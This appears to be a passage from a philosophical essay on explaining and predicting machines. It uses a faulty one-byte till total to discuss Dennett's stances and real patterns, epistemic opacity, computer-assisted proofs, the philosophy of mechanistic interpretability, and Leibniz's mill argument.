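Suppose that the till's program belongs to a system of a million lines. With a debugger that replays the run, a programmer can in a few minutes find the instruction that turned 210 into 29. She can then explain this output and say how to correct it without understanding the system. She may have read only forty lines, and have no idea how the system handles refunds or what it does at midnight.

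A recording that explains nothing by itself can still be the evidence that decides between two explanations. Suppose she eventually learns the whole system and gives the total a second byte, but one till prints 29 again for the same basket. The till may still be running the old version, or cosmic radiation may have turned the ninth binary digit of 285 from 1 to 0, which also leaves 29. She can't tell which happened from her knowledge of the program, but she can by replaying a recording, because a replay repeats only what the program and its inputs determine. The replay will print 29 if the old version caused the mistake and 285 if a flipped digit did.

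The distinction matters for claims about larger machines, because people often cite engineers' ability to trace any individual output of a computer as proof that they understand the computer. Tracing the 29 took forty lines because the cause lay in one place. If an output depended on half the system, explaining it might require understanding half the system.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can often predict a machine better by ignoring most of its state. His main example in *Real Patterns* (1991) is the Game of Life. Each cell of its grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

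Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider consists of five cells that reappear in the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells away along that diagonal. Finding its position by simulation would take 100,000 cell updates, even counting only the 25 cells around it at each step.

The quick prediction is correct only if nothing gets in the glider's way. A glider that meets another shape may disappear or turn into something else, so a forecaster who doesn't check the whole path will sometimes be wrong. Dennett accepted this risk of error in exchange for a faster prediction.

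Recognising patterns saves more work as the machine gets larger. The Game of Life is universal, so a large enough grid could contain a computer that plays chess. Finding its next move from the cells alone would require updating an enormous number of them over an enormous number of steps. Someone who realises that the grid is playing chess can instead consider what a good player would do. If the computer's queen is under attack and one obvious move saves it, the computer will probably make that move.

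Dennett had earlier used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting, which he called stances. In the physical stance, the forecaster uses the laws of physics and the state of the parts. In the design stance, the forecaster assumes that the machine will work as designed. In the intentional stance, the forecaster treats the machine as having beliefs and aims, and expects it to do what makes sense in the light of them. For the till, they lead to these predictions:

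| Basis of the prediction | Predicted total for 120, 90 and 75 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance: the state of every transistor | 29 | Yes, after a great many readings |
| Design stance, using the program as written | 29 | Yes |
| Design stance, using only what the program is for | 285 | No |
| Intentional stance: the till tries to charge the right amount | 285 | No |

If one basket in fifty costs more than 255 pence, the two predictions at the bottom are right 98 per cent of the time and require only ordinary addition. They are wrong only for the baskets above 255 pence, which are the ones someone will want explained. Critics have made a similar point about the intentional stance in general, which assumes more rationality than real people and machines have.

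### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He drew a row of black and white squares out of 900 dots, then changed some of the dots at random. A full list takes 900 binary digits, one for each dot. If only nine dots have changed, one can describe the squares in a few words and list the exceptions. Each exception takes ten digits, enough to number 1,024 positions, so the list takes 90. With 90 changed dots, the list takes 900 digits and this method saves nothing, though a more efficient code would still be shorter than the full list. When half the dots have changed at random, no pattern remains.

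By this test, the one-byte total is a real pattern in the till's behaviour, because one sentence about it replaces a list of results for every basket. But two people could describe the same noisy picture using different patterns, each with its own exceptions. As the blog New Savanna (2018) presents Dennett's view, beliefs and desires resemble centres of gravity, which help people predict how objects move but are not separate things inside them. On this view, if two accounts of a machine's beliefs fitted its whole history equally well, no deeper fact would decide between them.

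Such patterns may matter even to someone who can compute everything. The Spanish article *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply to the philosopher Robert Nozick about an extraterrestrial able to compute every physical chain of causes. Dennett maintained that such a being would miss something real if it never took up the higher stances.

The till example suggests that the extraterrestrial would lack a generalisation. It could predict each wrong total exactly, even if the customer bought the three items in another order or the program ran on a different chip, though almost every voltage would differ. But it would not learn from these separate calculations that all the wrong totals have the same cause, or that a second byte would correct them all.

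Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor also required a belief to be an actual state inside the machine that helps to cause its behaviour. The till's total meets this requirement, since an engineer can point to the byte that stores it, change it and watch the printed number change. Dennett's counterexample is a chess program whose behaviour suggested that it thought it should get its queen out early, although no line of the program contained that aim and the tendency came from all its rules together.

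Both patterns are equally useful for prediction, so the dispute hardly matters to a forecaster. It matters to a programmer who wants to change the behaviour, because she can correct the total in one place, but there may be no single place to change for the queen.

### Opacity and the person who looks

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process, such as a computation, epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. He calls it essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the first kind weak opacity.

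Both definitions make opacity relative to a knower. The till is opaque to a customer who sees only the printed 29, but not to the programmer with a debugger. Essential opacity depends on the kind of knower rather than the individual. No human lives long enough to read through even a few seconds of a fast machine's steps, but a creature that lived for a million years and forgot nothing could.

Whether a process is opaque under these definitions also depends on which elements are relevant. To explain the 29, the programmer needs the prices, the size of the byte and the fact that the program ignores the carry digit. If these are the relevant elements, the process isn't opaque to her. If every transistor counts, no modern computer has ever been transparent to anyone, including the people who designed it. A machine can therefore be essentially opaque to someone who wants to check every step and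 clear to someone who wants to know why a total was wrong.

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits experience, since a programmer can know more of a system this month than last. But the number of steps someone knows is a poor measure of how opaque a system is to them. A person who knows every step of the till's program except what happens to the carry digit still can't explain the 29.

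Most accounts attribute opacity to a person's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill, poor working practices or human nature. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity has other sources. Lost information would be a simple example. If the till keeps only its final total, 29 could have come from one item at 29 pence, the three items above or many other baskets. No amount of skill or intelligence could recover the prices from that byte.

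Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models and calls opacity a design feature of them, because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time. Nobody can survey an ordinary computer's steps in real time either. The important difference is that an engineer who stops a language model finds a number that nobody assigned to any purpose, whereas the byte that holds 210 in the till is the total so far because a programmer made it so.

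### A proof too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions with a common border must differ. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a still smaller map would also need five colours, which is a contradiction. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and no one could check all its work by hand.

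In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the concept of proof. He held that mathematicians had until then been able to survey a proof, meaning they could go through all of it and see that each step was correct. For part of this proof, they had to rely on evidence that the computer and its program worked, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. On his view, mathematical knowledge would then rest partly on experiment.

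Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to check it and not part of what makes it a proof, so the computer had only given mathematicians another way of checking. In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that people may accept a computer's result much as they accept the word of a competent person, unless they have reason to doubt it. People also make mistakes when they calculate, as Lovelace's astronomers found, so accepting a long proof done by hand also rests partly on trust.

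These replies successfully defend claims to knowledge. Someone with good evidence that a till adds correctly can know the total of a thousand-item bill without adding anything. But the till's reliability is only a reason to believe that the total is right, and doesn't explain why it is. A person can learn from a perfectly reliable source that the till will print 29 and have no idea how that could happen. The four-colour proof gives mathematicians a partial understanding. They can follow the argument about the smallest map and see why checking the list is enough, but they can't see why each arrangement on it passes.

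Other philosophers point out that mathematicians already share the work of understanding. About a hundred authors wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure, and it fills more than 10,000 pages. Each expert understands a part and relies on the others for the rest.

When a question spans two people's areas, shared understanding answers it only if somebody puts the parts together. Suppose one programmer wrote the till's addition when the shop sold only sweets, and chose a single byte because no basket ever cost more than two pounds. Years later a colleague added kitchenware to the price list. Both did their jobs correctly, and together they know everything needed to explain the 29, but nobody can explain it until they talk to each other.

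### What counts as an explanation of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that if a neural network f turns an input x into an output y, a trace of all its calculations is a formal proof that f(x) = y. They call this trace the straightforward explanation. Every network has one for every input, at the lowest of Marr's levels. They argue that it is not typically a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

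One argument connects understanding with compression, which means describing many observations briefly by using the regularities among them. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation has to compress the data in a form that helps people understand it.

It also has to match what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. The shopkeeper's discount shows the difference:

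| | After the first item | After the second | After the third | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual program | 120 | 210 | 29 | 29 |
| Program with a discount | 120 | 210 | 285 | 29 |

The discount story predicts the machine's output correctly for every basket below 512 pence, but the third intermediate value shows that the machine doesn't work that way. Checking an explanation against the intermediate values repairs the weakness in de Regt's criterion, at least where people can read those values. The check can't replace the criterion, because the complete trace also matches every intermediate value, and the requirement that people can use the explanation is still needed to exclude it.

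Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purposes. The shopkeeper may only need to know that bills over £2.55 are wrong, while the programmer needs to know about the byte, and someone repairing the chip needs to know which wire holds the carry. They cite researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

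They nevertheless believe that each network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. They borrow their argument from a defence of scientific theories. Networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. Likewise, if a researcher's account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, it would be a strange coincidence if the account were badly wrong.

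The second step is reasonable, and they give an example of a successful explanation, which accounts for the addition network by its five clocks. The claim that there is only one ideal explanation is less convincing. Any compact account of a noisy network has to leave something out, and two accounts could leave out different things, as with Dennett's spoiled picture. Both could be called approximations to the same full mechanism, but that mechanism is the complete trace for every input, which they don't regard as a good explanation.

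A good explanation of a network might also fail to explain the product that contains it. If a language model at a checkout passes the prices to a separate calculator, a wrong total may come from the calculator. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit, since they define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the network itself.

Their largest assumption is that people can understand what they find. They call a concept alien if a network relies on it but nobody could translate it into terms that people grasp. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. They offer both as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and say the field would face insurmountable obstacles if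 the weak form were false.

They suggest that the explanation should be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights, n. An explanation that meets this condition may still be too long for a person to read. For a network with a trillion weights, an explanation of √n characters would have a million characters, about as many as two long novels. An explanation of n^0.9 characters would also meet the condition, but it would have about 63 billion characters. At 1,000 characters a minute, a person would need about 120 years to read it without a break.

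### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine whose structure enabled it to think, feel and perceive. He argued that if someone enlarged it in proportion until a visitor could walk in, as into a mill, the visitor would find only parts that push one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances without parts, not to machines.

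A visitor to an enlarged till, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, would see only parts that push one another. None of the parts looks like a total, but the till adds. So failing to see a property among the parts doesn't prove that the machine lacks it. A defender of Leibniz can answer that addition is different because the visitor, once told which wires stand for which digits, can work out from the pushes alone that the machine must produce sums of up to eight digits. Nobody knows how to show in the same way that a machine must feel or perceive anything.

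That difference is real, but it concerns what people can explain. To conclude that the machine perceives nothing, Leibniz also needs the premise that a machine can have only properties that people, or at least an ideal reasoner, could deduce from the movements of its parts. Someone who thinks that perception depends on physical processes in a way that nobody can deduce will reject this premise.

People often infer that a machine has no mind because engineers know exactly how it works. This inference assumes that nothing with a fully known mechanism has a mind. Suppose neuroscientists completed a perfect account of a woman's brain. She would still have a mind, since learning about her brain need not change it. Having a mind doesn't require knowing one's own mechanism either. Many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can follow their inputs and outputs, as noted in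 an earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026).

The opposite inference, that a machine must have a mind of its own because nobody can tell what it will do next, relies on the unstated premise that only things with minds are unpredictable. But nobody can predict whether Antihydra will ever stop, and few people would credit its table of instructions with a mind. Few would credit Turing's sixteen-figure program with one either, even if nobody can predict its replies. Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. The till surprises the shopkeeper but not the programmer, and whether it has a mind can't depend on which of them is making the prediction.

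Some philosophers do connect prediction with minds. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance has beliefs, in the only sense in which anything does. Someone who accepts this must credit a good chess computer with beliefs even after reading every bit of its state, but has no reason to credit a roulette wheel with any, however unpredictable it is. Critics reply that Dennett's view credits too many things with beliefs. It also doesn't address the feelings and perceptions that Leibniz had in mind.
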